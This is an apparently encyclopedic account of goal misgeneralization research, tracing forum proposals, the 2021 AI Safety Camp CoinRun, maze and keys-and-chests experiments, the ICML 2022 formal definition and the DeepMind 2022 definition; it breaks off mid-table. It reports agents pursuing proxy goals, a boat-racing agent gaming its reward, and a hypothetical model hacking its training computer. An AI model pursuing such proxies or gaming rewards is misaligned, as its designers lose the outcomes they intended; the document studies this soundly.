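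To show that the agent was still competent, Barnett wanted to test it in a much larger maze than any it had trained on. He also wanted to compare it with two hand-written programs, one designed to collect keys as efficiently as possible and the other to open chests as efficiently as possible. If the trained agent behaved more like the key collector, observers could be confident that it had learned the proxy.

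A reader said the result might depend on how much the agent can see. An agent that sees the whole grid could learn to go to the nearest key and then the nearest chest, which still works when keys are common. An agent that sees only the five-by-five area around it would have to explore, and always picking up a key would be a good habit during training. The reader expected the failure to be more likely with the smaller view.

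Another commenter thought the environment was one of the best suggestions so far, but doubted that collecting keys would be evidence of mesa-optimization if the agent's policy was very simple. Someone replied by asking why mesa-optimization mattered, since the argument for risk requires only that "capabilities generalize, but the objective doesn't". The commenter agreed that the demonstration would be exciting either way, and had only wanted to warn that an inner alignment failure doesn't necessarily involve a mesa-optimizer.

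The reply was right, and a later forum post used Barnett's game to make the same point. A small network that does no explicit search could learn to head for the nearest key, and it would then behave just like an agent that maximizes keys. The post suggested calling the problem "malign generalization", a name similar to "goal misgeneralization", which became standard in 2022.

### The AI Safety Camp's preprint

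Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco, Jacob Pfau, James Le and Lee Sharkey met through the 2021 AI Safety Camp. Koch and Langosco contributed equally, and the camp and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy paid for the work. In the preprint, the team thanked Shah and Hubinger, two of the people who had called for these experiments, for guidance and feedback throughout the project.

The team defines an objective robustness failure for an agent that is trained on a reward R and then faces a changed environment. The failure occurs if the agent now earns little reward because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different objective", R′. An agent has such an objective if describing it as pursuing R′ helps predict what it does, which is the intentional stance that Shah had recommended. This criterion excludes an agent that acts at random, and it doesn't require the network to represent R′ internally.

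The failure requires a training environment varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over, because otherwise it may just memorize sequences of moves. It also requires a proxy that roughly tracks the true reward in training but not in the test. The team thought both conditions were very easy to meet, since almost every real problem needs varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. Whether the failure occurs then depends mostly on whether the network's inductive biases lead it to learn such a proxy. The team's reasons why training might favor a proxy follow the 2019 paper on learned optimization. One is that the true reward may be rare while the proxy is common. If the difficulty lies in predicting the true reward, a larger network might do better because it can model that reward more accurately.

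All four experiments use adapted games from Procgen, a set of arcade-style games in which a program generates each level. Researchers use it to study generalization, because an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few levels. The agent sees only the image on the screen. The team's networks had no memory of earlier frames and none of the special optimization layers that Hubinger had thought might be necessary.

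The team trained the agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. The network has two outputs. The actor chooses the next action, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. When an action turns out better than the critic expected, PPO makes it more likely, but a clipping rule removes the incentive to change its probability by more than 20 percent in one round. Unless the team stated otherwise, each agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, an average of 2,000 steps per level. One run took about 30 hours on a single V100 graphics processor, so other researchers could repeat the work without much computing power.

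### CoinRun

In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which earns the reward. The team trained an agent on the ordinary game and then tested it on new levels with the coin in a random place that the agent could reach.

The agent generally ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often missed it and continued competently to the end of the level. The agent earned little reward, and its behavior fits "reach the far right end" much better than "get the coin".

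This experiment is the best answer to Hubinger's worry about triviality. The ordinary game already puts the coin at the end, so the team didn't build the proxy into the training levels. The design closely matches "Objective unidentifiability", but the team credits no earlier proposal for the test.

Langosco and Sharkey's team also measured how much evidence the agent needs to learn the right goal. It trained a series of agents, each with the coin randomly placed in a different small share of cases. The shares were 0, 2, 3, 6 and 11 percent in one version of the figures and 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 percent in another. The team then tested every agent with the coin always randomly placed. It counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end, and an objective failure when the agent missed the coin and reached the end.

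Failures of objective became rarer as the share of levels with randomly placed coins rose. The commenter adamShimi noted from the chart in jbkjr and Langosco's forum post that a 2 percent share was enough to cut them to about a third. That is around 2,000 levels if the team used its usual 100,000. The result suggests that a little varied data can help a lot, but designers have to know which feature to vary, and in CoinRun the team had already guessed that the coin's position was the problem.

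Failures of capability became more common, though. adamShimi suggested that a few random coins might teach the agent that running right isn't enough, but not make it competent at anything more complicated. Some of the drop in objective failures may therefore come from agents that died before they could reach the end. The share of levels in which the agent gets the coin is a better measure of success, and it can't be inferred from the drop in objective failures alone.

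### Two mazes

For its first maze experiment, the team credits Hubinger's green-arrow proposal. Procgen's Maze game normally puts a piece of cheese in a random spot, and the agent earns its reward by reaching it. The team trained an agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner, and then tested it in the ordinary game. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner. (The preprint's main text twice has "lower right", but its caption and the forum post both have the upper corner.)

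Hubinger worried that an agent would learn to follow a visible marker when its designers wanted it to reach a place. The camp's agent made the opposite mistake, learning to go to a place instead of following the marker. The team hypothesized that running right, or up and right, is simple in terms of the agent's actions, so the agent learns that rather than learning to recognize a coin or a piece of cheese. adamShimi objected that finding a particular corner of a maze is much more complicated than always moving right, and wondered whether agents need fewer corrective examples when the proxy is only slightly simpler than the goal. The team hadn't tested this.

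In the second maze experiment, the reward during training was a yellow gem placed at random, so its position gave the agent no advantage. In the test, the agent had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It went to the yellow star, except when it occasionally got stuck in a corner, so it had generalized by color rather than shape. The team named no outside source for this experiment.

It's debatable whether this is a failure. A yellow star is the wrong choice if the designers wanted gems, as the team pointed out, but nothing in the training data made shape matter more than color. The agent's preference is better evidence of its inductive biases than of a mistake. adamShimi asked whether adding yellow objects of other shapes to the training levels would make the agent prefer gems, which would be a natural next experiment.

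### Keys and Chests in practice

The team credited Barnett for the last game and built it from Procgen's Heist. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In both, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened and nothing for keys.

In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally, it fixated on the display of the keys it was carrying, in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those keys, leaving the remaining chests closed. Langosco and Sharkey's team described the objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

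The result is weaker than the one Barnett had hoped for, an agent that collected many keys and opened few chests or none. This agent often got to the chests eventually. Training also penalized detours only slightly, because the team used a discount factor of 0.999 per step, which makes a chest worth about 10 percent less after a delay of 100 steps. The team didn't report a comparison with hand-written key-collecting and chest-opening programs, which would have made its description of the agent easier to check. adamShimi proposed another description, in which the agent wants to collect all the keys and then open all the chests. That agent would have learned a wasteful order of work, which is a milder problem than valuing keys for their own sake.

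In this game, collecting keys was only a useful step toward the reward, whereas in CoinRun and the maze with cheese the proxy matched the true reward perfectly throughout training. Imperfect proxies like collecting keys are probably more common in real tasks.

The team called this case "instrumental goals", which could confuse readers of Hubinger's proposal. Hubinger used "instrumental" for a proxy that an agent increases by achieving the intended goal, like the robot that cleans the floor to fill its dustpan. Here, pursuing the proxy helps achieve the intended goal, because having more keys leads to more open chests. Hubinger called that the "side-effect" case and expected it to appear first in experiments, so the result fits his prediction.

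The evidence for the mazes and the keys is mainly descriptions and videos. This is enough to show that such failures exist, which is all Langosco and Sharkey's team claimed to show with these experiments. The team wrote that the experiments do not prove that the failures will occur in problems people care about. It based its case for that on its general arguments about proxies.

### Looking inside the CoinRun agent

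An earlier article, *Understanding RL Vision*, examined the internals of a network trained on CoinRun and found that it seemed to value the coin. The camp team's agent ignored the coin, so the team used the article's tools to investigate the difference. The post by jbkjr and Langosco reports the results.

The critic could in principle have assigned value to the coin even as the actor ran past it. To check, the team looked at which parts of the screen raised the critic's value estimate. The coin appeared to raise it when in its usual place, but generally did not when placed elsewhere.

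The team then looked for features, patterns that parts of the network respond to. In the ordinary game, one feature clearly seemed to detect coins. With random coins, several features combined coins with saws or colored ground, which the team found inconclusive. The clearest evidence came from following the critic's estimate through one whole episode. It may have risen a little when the coin appeared, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the wall at the far right. The critic and the actor therefore both seemed to favor the end of the level.

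Jacob Hilton, who had helped the team with the tools, had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level. He had several reservations about the interpretability tests, however:

- CoinRun exists in an original version and a slightly different Procgen version. The network that the team examined had trained on the original, but the test levels came from the Procgen version, so they were more unfamiliar to the network than the team had realized.
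- The team used the changed levels both to choose which features to examine and to measure how much value they carried. A coin feature could still have mattered a little without being strong enough for the method to select it.
- If the coin did matter less, the network might have been detecting it less strongly, or it might have detected it and given it less weight. Hilton expected a mixture of both.
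- The tools illustrate a feature with the most extreme examples, so coins can appear in most of the pictures even if the feature depends on them only slightly.

These objections weaken the explanation of how the network works, but they hardly affect the finding about its behavior. The team had also run the article's published network on the changed levels, and it ignored the coin too. This is a useful check because a different group had trained that network.

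Readers were pleased to have real examples. Shah wrote that he was glad someone had finally run the experiments, and he liked CoinRun best because it showed most clearly that the agent still had its skills but no longer pursued the intended objective. His newsletter covered the experiments on 26 June 2021, according to the links under *2-D Robustness*. Neel Nanda suggested turning the videos into short clips, like the popular recording of an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that scored points by driving in circles and never finished the race. The team had hoped CoinRun would become as popular an example of goal misgeneralization as the boat was of badly chosen rewards.

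### Two ways to frame the problem

The team published the experiments and a separate post about terminology on the same day. The post compares two ways of dividing up the alignment problem.

The "objective-focused" approach comes from the 2019 paper on learned optimization and *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*. Designers first have to find an objective that would be good in every situation, then make sure the trained system pursues it. The team thought this would be useful if future systems plan around goals researchers can find inside them, but saw a problem with the behavioral objective. If an observer assumes everything an agent does is optimal, the agent can never be bad at pursuing its objective, and if the observer allows for mistakes, somebody has to decide what counts as one.

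In the "generalization-focused" approach, designers must first get the behavior they want on the training distribution, then make sure the system behaves acceptably everywhere else. Outer alignment becomes much easier to check because it concerns only situations the system has trained on. The agent's goals matter only for predicting what it will do in new situations. Failures range from agents that become helpless to agents that competently do the wrong thing.

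CoinRun can illustrate how the two approaches describe the same evidence differently. In the objective-focused approach, rewarding the coin was a good choice, but the agent failed to adopt that objective. In the generalization-focused approach, the agent behaved well in training but generalized badly, and "it wants to reach the end" is a convenient summary of how it generalized.

The team traced the generalization-focused approach to a talk and various comments by Shah. In his planned newsletter summary, Shah said he strongly preferred this approach, but he warned that his opinion was not independent evidence, because the description of it came from his presentations, his comments and his conversations with the authors. His influence on the team therefore went beyond the feedback that the preprint acknowledges.

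Under either approach, the team avoided calling its results "inner alignment" failures because many readers associate the term with mesa-optimization and might think the team had produced the first mesa-optimizer. It chose "objective robustness" instead, though it wasn't fully satisfied with that term and asked the community to discuss alternatives. The commenter abergal preferred "inner alignment" for all failures of this kind and "mesa optimization failures" for those involving an internal search. Another commenter, Ofer, asked about a model that hacks the computer it is training on. Because the harm happens during training, it was unclear whether the generalization-focused approach would call this a failure of outer alignment.

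One reader raised the more basic problem that every robustness failure seemed interpretable as a failure of objective, and asked for an example of a capability failure that wasn't. The team had partly conceded the point in a footnote. If capability means skill at earning the intended reward, then any incompetent agent also has the wrong behavioral objective.

As with the red-door maze, the distinction can still be useful if one description predicts the agent's next run better than the other. The team used a rough version of the distinction to count CoinRun failures, recording only whether the agent died, got stuck or reached the end. That works for CoinRun, where the likely proxy is obvious, but it would be much harder to apply to a system whose possible goals nobody has listed in advance.

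### Credits, the claim to be first, and the workshop

Langosco and Sharkey's team named the 2019 paper on learned optimization as its "main inspiration" and credited Hubinger with the term "objective robustness". The team cited Jan Leike and colleagues for the reward-result gap, and *2-D Robustness* for the distinction between failures of capability and failures of objective. The reference list therefore includes work by three forum authors alongside ordinary academic papers, but it omits Yudkowsky's article on daemons and Jessica Taylor's post on subsystems.

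The 2021 preprint also doesn't cite *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, which contains the general design and the request for credit. The omission is small, because the team cited Hubinger's follow-up post, which opens by mentioning the earlier one, and thanked him by name.

The team claimed to provide, to its knowledge, "the first explicit empirical demonstrations" of objective robustness failures. The word "explicit" makes this a much narrower claim, because an earlier experiment could have produced the same behavior under another name without contradicting it. The team accepted that deep reinforcement learning practitioners may already know that such failures are possible, and said only that there had been little discussion of them as a separate category. Elsewhere in the preprint, the team dropped the qualification and wrote that, as far as it knew, nobody had demonstrated the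 phenomenon before. A single earlier example would refute this much bolder claim.

A version of the paper went to the ICML workshop *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* on 23 July 2021. The audience was close to the one the team wanted, since its forum post had said it most hoped to convince researchers on out-of-distribution robustness. Much of the program that ICML lists is about how well networks estimate their own uncertainty or recognize unfamiliar data. The poster addressed a different problem, because a network can recognize that a level is unfamiliar without giving any indication of which goal it will pursue there.

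The workshop abstract has an extra sentence on why capable agents with the wrong objective pose different risks from agents that do nothing useful. It also describes the paper as giving "a partial characterization" of the causes. ICML's entry lists only Langosco and Sharkey, with no explanation for the other three authors' absence. It is a poor guide to who did the work, because it omits Koch, whom the preprint marks as an equal contributor with Langosco.

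## The ICML 2022 paper: a formal definition and a rewritten account of its sources

The 16-page paper that ICML published in July 2022 differs considerably from the 2021 preprint. In the preprint, the team treated the behavioral objective informally and wrote that a formal definition was outside the project's scope. In the ICML version, Langosco and colleagues formally define it, report several new experiments, and give a different account of where the idea came from.

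### Agents and devices

The definition rests on a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) for deciding whether a system has a goal at all. The method starts by distinguishing between treating a system as a device, which means looking for a rule that turns its inputs into outputs, and treating it as an agent, which means looking for something it is trying to achieve. The distinction comes from Daniel Dennett, whose intentional stance the camp team had already used in 2021.

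Which description works better depends on the system. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, while Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that suggests moves in the Go program AlphaGo can play well without search, and "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. A system can therefore count as an agent without planning. This suited the team, which wanted to study wrong goals without claiming to have found a mesa-optimizer.

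To turn this into a calculation, the observer records a trajectory, written τ, which is the sequence of situations the system met and actions it took. If the observer knew that the system was pursuing a particular reward function R, they could work out how likely it was to produce that trajectory, p_agt(τ | R). Nobody knows R in advance, so the method considers every candidate, gives each a starting weight η_agt(R), called its prior, and takes the weighted average:

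p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

This is the agent mixture. The device mixture is the same kind of average over rules d for choosing actions:

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The likelihood for a device is easy to define, because running the rule in the environment determines how often each trajectory occurs. For an agent, the observer must also assume how well the agent pursues its goal. Langosco and colleagues mention two options. One is the maximum entropy model, in which the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(R(τ)), so trajectories that earn more reward are exponentially more likely. The other is to train a new agent on R and observe what it does, which they concede is usually intractable.

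A small example shows why a goal can explain behavior so efficiently. Suppose a system in a maze of 400 squares takes 20 steps to one of them, with only one best move at each step. One goal in 400 fits the path. If the observer doesn't know how often the agent makes mistakes and averages over every error rate from 0 to 1, a run of 20 correct moves has a probability of 1/21. The agent mixture therefore gives the path a probability of at least 1 in 8,400. Picking one of four directions at random at each step would produce the path about once in a trillion attempts. A device with a rule like "go straight until you face a wall" can give the path a higher probability than random choice does, but the rule can't explain why the system turns left at one junction and right at another that looks the same.

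### Definition 2.1

According to Definition 2.1, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if two things are true in the unfamiliar test environment:

- The policy earns little reward.
- On average over the trajectories it produces, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

The household robot that loads clean glasses into the dishwasher meets both conditions. The one that gets stuck on the patterned carpet also gets little reward, but no goal explains its movements better than a simple rule does, so it fails the second condition. A robot that finds the dirty mug on the windowsill fails the first condition.

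The observer can then ask which goal the policy is pursuing. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each candidate after seeing the trajectory is

η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

The behavioral objective is now a probability distribution over possible goals instead of a single reward function. Under the 2019 definition, even a brick had a behavioral objective, but the new definition can class it as a device rather than an agent. Langosco and colleagues similarly criticize Jan Leike's reward-result gap for omitting systems that don't appear to optimize anything.

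Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behavior alone cannot separate an agent's goal from its skill. Their result still applies to this definition, which therefore depends on prior assumptions about how agents make mistakes and which goals are plausible. These assumptions are at least explicit, so a critic can change them and repeat the calculation.

The formal definition, Definition 2.1, also omits a requirement of the team's informal one, that the agent appear to optimize a reward R′ different from the intended reward R. Suppose the test levels of CoinRun put the coin on a ledge too high to reach, and the agent spends the whole level jumping at it. The agent earns no reward and its behavior is plainly goal-directed, so it satisfies both conditions of the formal definition even though its goal is the right one. An observer could catch the mistake by checking whether R itself is the most probable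 goal, but the definition doesn't require this check. It also doesn't specify how low the reward must be to count as "low".

### The test on a grid

Laurent Orseau, the first author of the agents-and-devices paper, ran the calculation for four kinds of path on a 20-by-20 grid. The first leads to the goal in its usual place. The second, the misgeneralizing case, leads to the goal's old location after the goal has moved. The third, the robust case, leads to the goal wherever it is. The fourth, the capability failure, imitates a policy that has memorized one route but starts somewhere else, and it moves at random for 50 steps unless it crosses that route.

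The results are negative log-likelihoods, so a smaller number means a better explanation. The last column recalculates the probability from the printed figures.

| Path | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Reported probability of an agent | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar maze | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 | 0.9999997 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 | 0.9999999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 | 0.047 |
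| Robust policy | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 | 0.999999998 |

Getting from the first two numbers to a probability requires one more prior, for how likely the system was to be an agent in the first place. The appendix by Langosco and colleagues specifies uniform priors over the possible goals and over the possible devices, but none between agents and devices. It does state that the team followed the earlier method, and Orseau and colleagues gave each side a prior of one half. In that case

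P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)) = 1 / (1 + e^(a − d))

where a and d are the negative log-likelihoods for the agent and device mixtures. For the misgeneralizing path, a − d is 14.1 − 30 = −15.9. The agent mixture makes this path about 8 million times as probable as the device mixture does, and the probability of an agent is 0.9999999. The reported 0.9999 is the same number cut off after four decimals.

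For the capability failure, a − d is 3, which gives a probability of 1/(1 + e³), or 0.047, instead of the reported 0.0674. Rounding can account for the difference. Both inputs are reported as whole numbers, so the true gap could be anywhere from 2 to 4, and the probability anywhere from 0.12 to 0.018. A gap of 2.63 would produce 0.0674, so the reported figures are consistent with equal priors.

A system that picks one of four directions at random 50 times has a probability of 4⁻⁵⁰ of producing any particular path, and the negative logarithm of that is 69.3. The device mixture's score of 69 on the capability failure is therefore no better than chance, and the agent mixture did slightly worse. The path counts as a device's mainly because no goal explains it, and the margin between the two mixtures is much smaller than in the other three rows.

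The calculation sorts clear cases correctly, but this is a modest test. The team constructed the paths by rule, without training a network, and a random walk is about the easiest capability failure to recognize. An agent that navigates well through half the maze and then gets stuck would be a harder case. The caption also refers to the paths pictured beside the table, so each row probably describes one path, whereas the definition requires an average.

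### Where the definition stops being usable

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge limits to their definition. A useful prior over objectives is generally hard to choose, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large or complex environments. They also find the division into agents and devices somewhat restrictive, since a system of several agents doesn't fit naturally into either category. They leave a better understanding of agency to future work, including how an agent can be part of the environment it acts on.

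In the grid, the possible goals were the squares a system could reach. A game seen as pixels has no such list, so the team did not apply Definition 2.1 to CoinRun, the mazes or the keys. For those experiments, it proposed a likely goal and argued that the behavior fit, which it considered sufficient because it only needed to show that some plausible proxy existed. The formal definition makes the concept more precise, but the main evidence for goal misgeneralization doesn't depend on it.

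The team also left out the original method's goal switching. Orseau and colleagues let an agent's goal change during a trajectory, with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, because people often abandon one aim for another halfway. Without switching, each agent has a single goal from start to finish, which would make it awkward to describe an agent that first gathers keys and then turns to the chests.

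### New measurements in the games

The July version keeps the four games from the preprint but now gives numerical evidence for some of them. It also describes the behavior as consistent across ten random seeds, meaning ten training runs that differ only in their random numbers. In the revised preprint of September 2022, Langosco and colleagues changed "ten" to "multiple" without explanation.

The team replaced the gems and star in the second maze with diagonal lines and a gem. The agent now trained on a yellow diagonal line, then chose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102), excluding cases in which it had to pass through the red line to get there. Its preference for color over shape therefore held with different objects. The caption now states explicitly that this is goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to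 collect lines.

In the first maze, the cheese was always in the same corner during training, so the agent had no evidence that the corner wasn't the goal. David Krueger proposed giving the agent such evidence, and the team trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right, varying the region from size 1 to 16. As the region grew, the agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But they kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the team found somewhat surprising.

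A proxy therefore doesn't have to be perfect for an agent to learn it. One likely reason is that heading for the corner hurts performance very little when the cheese is always nearby. In CoinRun, by contrast, placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the levels helped a lot. The coin could be anywhere in those levels, while a small region in the maze moves the cheese only slightly. The games differ in other ways too, but the distance between the goal and the proxy during training may matter more than how often they are apart.

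The team also worked out how often an agent that completely ignored the coin in CoinRun would run into it by accident. Even the agent that had never seen a displaced coin had a lower rate of goal misgeneralization than an agent ignoring the coin would have. The coin may have attracted it slightly, but deaths could also lower the rate, because only agents that reach the end of the level count as misgeneralizing.

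### What the critic values

In 2021 the team had searched the CoinRun network for features that detect coins, and Jacob Hilton had questioned how the team selected them. The new test avoids this problem by changing the image and recording the critic's estimate of future reward. The team used 950 images from the beginning, middle and end of levels and from beyond the end, with and without a coin in view. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than at the beginning or in the middle, but the presence of a coin made no significant difference at any stage.

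Langosco and colleagues also mapped how strongly each pixel affects the estimate. The maps highlight the end wall at least as much as the coin. The team cautions that the direction of an effect is often hard to read and that the coin might still matter somewhat.

In an ordinary level, an agent trying to reach the end wall behaves the same way as one that is only trying to move right. To distinguish the two, the team made the wall permeable. An agent that pursued what its critic valued should stop at the wall, or come back after passing through. The agent instead kept moving right and went through the wall every time it got there (n = 114), although in a typical episode the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. "Move right" is therefore a better description of the agent's behavior than "go to the wall".

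The team concludes that the actor and the critic learned different proxies, and that the actor's is "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". Attributing a goal to the critic takes some interpretation, because in PPO the critic only predicts reward and has no part in choosing actions after training. Each successful training episode also ended at the coin, next to the wall, so neither part of the network was trained on what lay beyond that point. Their outputs could therefore conflict there even if they had been consistent throughout training.

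The practical point holds despite this objection. If the actor can depart from the critic in a new situation, ensuring that the critic learns the true values would not guarantee that goal misgeneralization is prevented, because the agent could still pursue the wrong goal.

### A different account of the sources

The 2021 preprint named *Risks from Learned Optimization* as its "main inspiration", but the conference paper omits this sentence. Langosco and colleagues now credit the 2019 paper, together with Vladimir Mikulik's post, with perhaps being the first to distinguish the two kinds of failure explicitly. This is an important credit, but readers of the conference paper don't learn that the 2019 paper inspired the project.

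The conference paper also credits the analogy with evolution to a new source, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010) by Singh, Lewis and colleagues. They published it in an academic journal six years before Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about daemons, and studied which built-in rewards would best lead to evolutionary success across different environments. The camp team takes from it the finding that agents with limited experience or computing power often perform better on the true reward when they train on a proxy.

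The match is only partial. Singh and colleagues discuss how to choose a good reward function, and in their setting the designer should sometimes choose a proxy. In goal misgeneralization, the designer supplies the true reward and the agent learns to pursue a proxy anyway. The 2010 article came first in making the comparison with evolution and in noting that proxies can be useful, but the worry about a capable system with the wrong goal is closer to what Yudkowsky wrote.

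The ICML paper gives the forum authors their own paragraph, which traces "public non-academic discussions" of related concerns, and of the evolution analogy, back to at least 2016. The paragraph cites Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, with Jessica Taylor in a footnote, correcting the preprint's omissions.

In the same paragraph, Langosco and colleagues say that the early writers and the 2019 paper focused on goal misgeneralization caused by mesa-optimization. They argue that goal misgeneralization and mesa-optimization are distinct behaviors because each can occur without the other. A mesa-optimizer can even have the right objective and still pursue it by unacceptable means, as when a prediction system makes its own predictions come true. They state that their work does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization.

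This separation is correct and prevents the misunderstanding the team had worried about in 2021, but it is less accurate as history. Rohin Shah had argued in a 2019 forum comment that an agent could show the failure without any search, and a later post made the same point with Matthew Barnett's keys-and-chests example. The conference paper cites neither the comment nor the post, so a reader could easily conclude that the forum had discussed only the version with mesa-optimizers. The September revision adds a 2021 talk by Shah to the references.

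The team also dropped two of the preprint's caveats. In 2021 it had written that its experiments do not prove that such failures will occur in problems of interest, and that a better classification might one day replace the distinction between capability and objective. Neither caveat is in the conference paper's discussion section, which focuses on the limits of the formal definition. The July version lists among its contributions a demonstration that goal misgeneralization "can be a significant issue". In September the team toned this down and wrote that the paper "showcases" the failure.

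The paper shows signs of a hurried revision. The appendix still uses the labels "OR" and "CR" for the two failures, short for objective and capability robustness. A section on very advanced systems includes the claim that all reward functions are unidentifiable in the limit of general intelligence. This would be a striking result, but the section breaks off after the word "Consider".

### "Academic" and "empirical"

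In the paper's second section, Langosco and colleagues write that goal misgeneralization "has not been the focus of any previous academic work". This claim to novelty depends heavily on the words "academic" and "focus". "Academic" excludes everything on the Alignment Forum, so the claim is compatible with the paper's own history of the idea, which begins in 2016. The 2019 paper on learned optimization is harder to exclude, since it is a long technical paper with a reference list. Excluding it depends on the word "focus" and the argument that its real subject was mesa-optimization.

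The claim is defensible, but the paper's layout makes it look larger than it is. It appears on the second page, while the names of Yudkowsky, Christiano and Taylor first appear on the eighth. Before that, the only forum posts the paper cites are the two proposals behind the maze and keys experiments.

The word "empirical" limits the other claim to the experiments, but the claim's wording varies. In the abstract on the proceedings website, Langosco and colleagues claim "the first explicit empirical demonstrations", as they had in 2021. The abstract in the paper itself drops "explicit", and the related-work section adds "in deep RL systems". An older experiment with an image classifier could contradict the broadest version but not the one about deep reinforcement learning. An older experiment with a game-playing agent might contradict that one too, unless the word "explicit" rules it out.

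### Who did what on the team

The preprint listed Jack Koch first and Lee Sharkey last, while the conference paper lists Langosco, Koch, Sharkey, Pfau and David Krueger, in that order, and marks the first three as equal contributors. James Le was listed on the preprint but not on the conference paper, whose contributions statement and acknowledgements don't mention him or explain his omission.

The statement assigns the work in some detail:

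- Koch and Langosco "independently proposed the idea" of demonstrating goal misgeneralization.
- Sharkey suggested using Procgen and came up with the CoinRun test. He also conceived and ran the experiments on the actor and the critic, with help from Langosco.
- Koch, Langosco, Sharkey and Pfau set up and trained the CoinRun agent.
- Langosco and Pfau modified the games, and Langosco ran the series of training runs in CoinRun and the first maze.
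- Krueger proposed the definition in terms of agents and devices and the experiment with the growing cheese region, and made major contributions to the writing.
- Orseau ran the grid test to a specification by Langosco and Krueger.

"Independently" presumably means independently of each other. But now that the "main inspiration" sentence is gone, a reader might take it to mean that nobody had suggested such a demonstration before, although Evan Hubinger publicly asked for one in 2019. The paper still credits him for the first maze and thanks him for his guidance.

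Krueger joined only after the preprint was out, so the formal definition, listed first among the paper's contributions, did not come from the original AI Safety Camp group. Orseau, who had invented the paper's method with two colleagues, joined later still, after ICML had fixed the author list, so his involvement explains the choice of method less than one might expect. In the proceedings version, Langosco and colleagues thank him twice and call his contributions "worthy of authorship". The September revision lists him as the fifth of six authors, between Pfau and Krueger.

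## The DeepMind paper of October 2022: a broader definition and new examples

In their preprint of 4 October 2022, which they revised on 2 November, Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for any system that learns, including language models. The camp team's experiments all used reinforcement learning, and the team could apply its formal definition only to paths on a small grid. Shah and colleagues' definition has no formula for goal-directedness, but it includes a condition that the ICML definition lacks.

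### Capable of one thing, doing another

A neural network's behavior depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose two settings of these parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, both score well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Training could produce either one. So far, this describes every kind of misgeneralization, including the household robot that gets stuck on a patterned carpet.

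To narrow it down, Shah and colleagues define two more terms. A model is capable of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with teaching it from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording a language model's instructions or training it a little more on a small amount of data. A model's behavior is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well, with no tuning at all. Goal misgeneralization then occurs if three things are true in the test setting:

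- The model is capable of achieving the intended goal.
- Its behavior is not consistent with that goal.
- Its behavior is consistent with some other goal.

The robot that loads clean glasses into the dishwasher probably qualifies. It can see, grip and carry glasses, so a few corrections should be enough to teach it to leave the clean ones alone.

The first condition, which the agents-and-devices definition in the ICML paper lacks, rules out the CoinRun agent that keeps jumping at a coin on a ledge too high to reach. No amount of tuning will get that agent onto the ledge, so under the DeepMind definition its failure is not goal misgeneralization.

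This breadth makes the definition vague. It sets no threshold for "quickly" or for how well a model must do a task, and Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional. The phrase "consistent with a goal" is also very permissive. Taken literally, the definition gives even the bottle cap in the 2019 paper on learned optimization the goal of behaving like a bottle cap.

The team dealt with this when it chose its examples. It required each model to behave well in training and badly afterwards, to visibly keep some capabilities, and to have an attributable goal, meaning a non-trivial task that it does nearly as well as possible. The "non-trivial" condition rules out the bottle cap. But a model can visibly keep some capabilities without being capable of the intended goal, and a few of the examples show the kept capabilities more clearly than they show that the model could achieve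 the intended goal.

Langosco and colleagues were more hesitant to apply the concept of goal misgeneralization outside reinforcement learning. They thought it was hard to tell capability failures from goal failures in supervised learning, where a system learns from examples labeled with the right answers. An observer can recognize some of a maze agent's skills, such as getting around walls, wherever the agent is heading. A program that sorts pictures into two categories has much less behavior to separate into skills and goals.

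### Booking the wrong flight

Shah and colleagues illustrate the two parameter settings with a system that books flights. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of three features and books the one with the highest score. The training data impose four inequalities on the weights. Two sets of weights, [−1, −5, −3] and [1, −5, 2], satisfy all four, so both fit the training data equally well. At test time, the second set picks what they call the "pessimal" flight, the worst one available.

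The two sets agree only about the second feature, and some arithmetic shows how that can be enough. Take any pair of flights in which one should score higher, and write (a, b, c) for the better flight's features minus the other's. The two sets of weights both rank the pair correctly if

−a − 5b − 3c > 0

a − 5b + 2c > 0

When the better flight has less of the second feature, b is negative, so −5b adds the same positive amount to both lines. If that amount is large enough, it outweighs every difference between the two sets.

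Suppose, for illustration, that the features are the price in hundreds of dollars, the number of stops and the usual delay in hours.

| Flight | Price | Stops | Delay | Score with [−1, −5, −3] | Score with [1, −5, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
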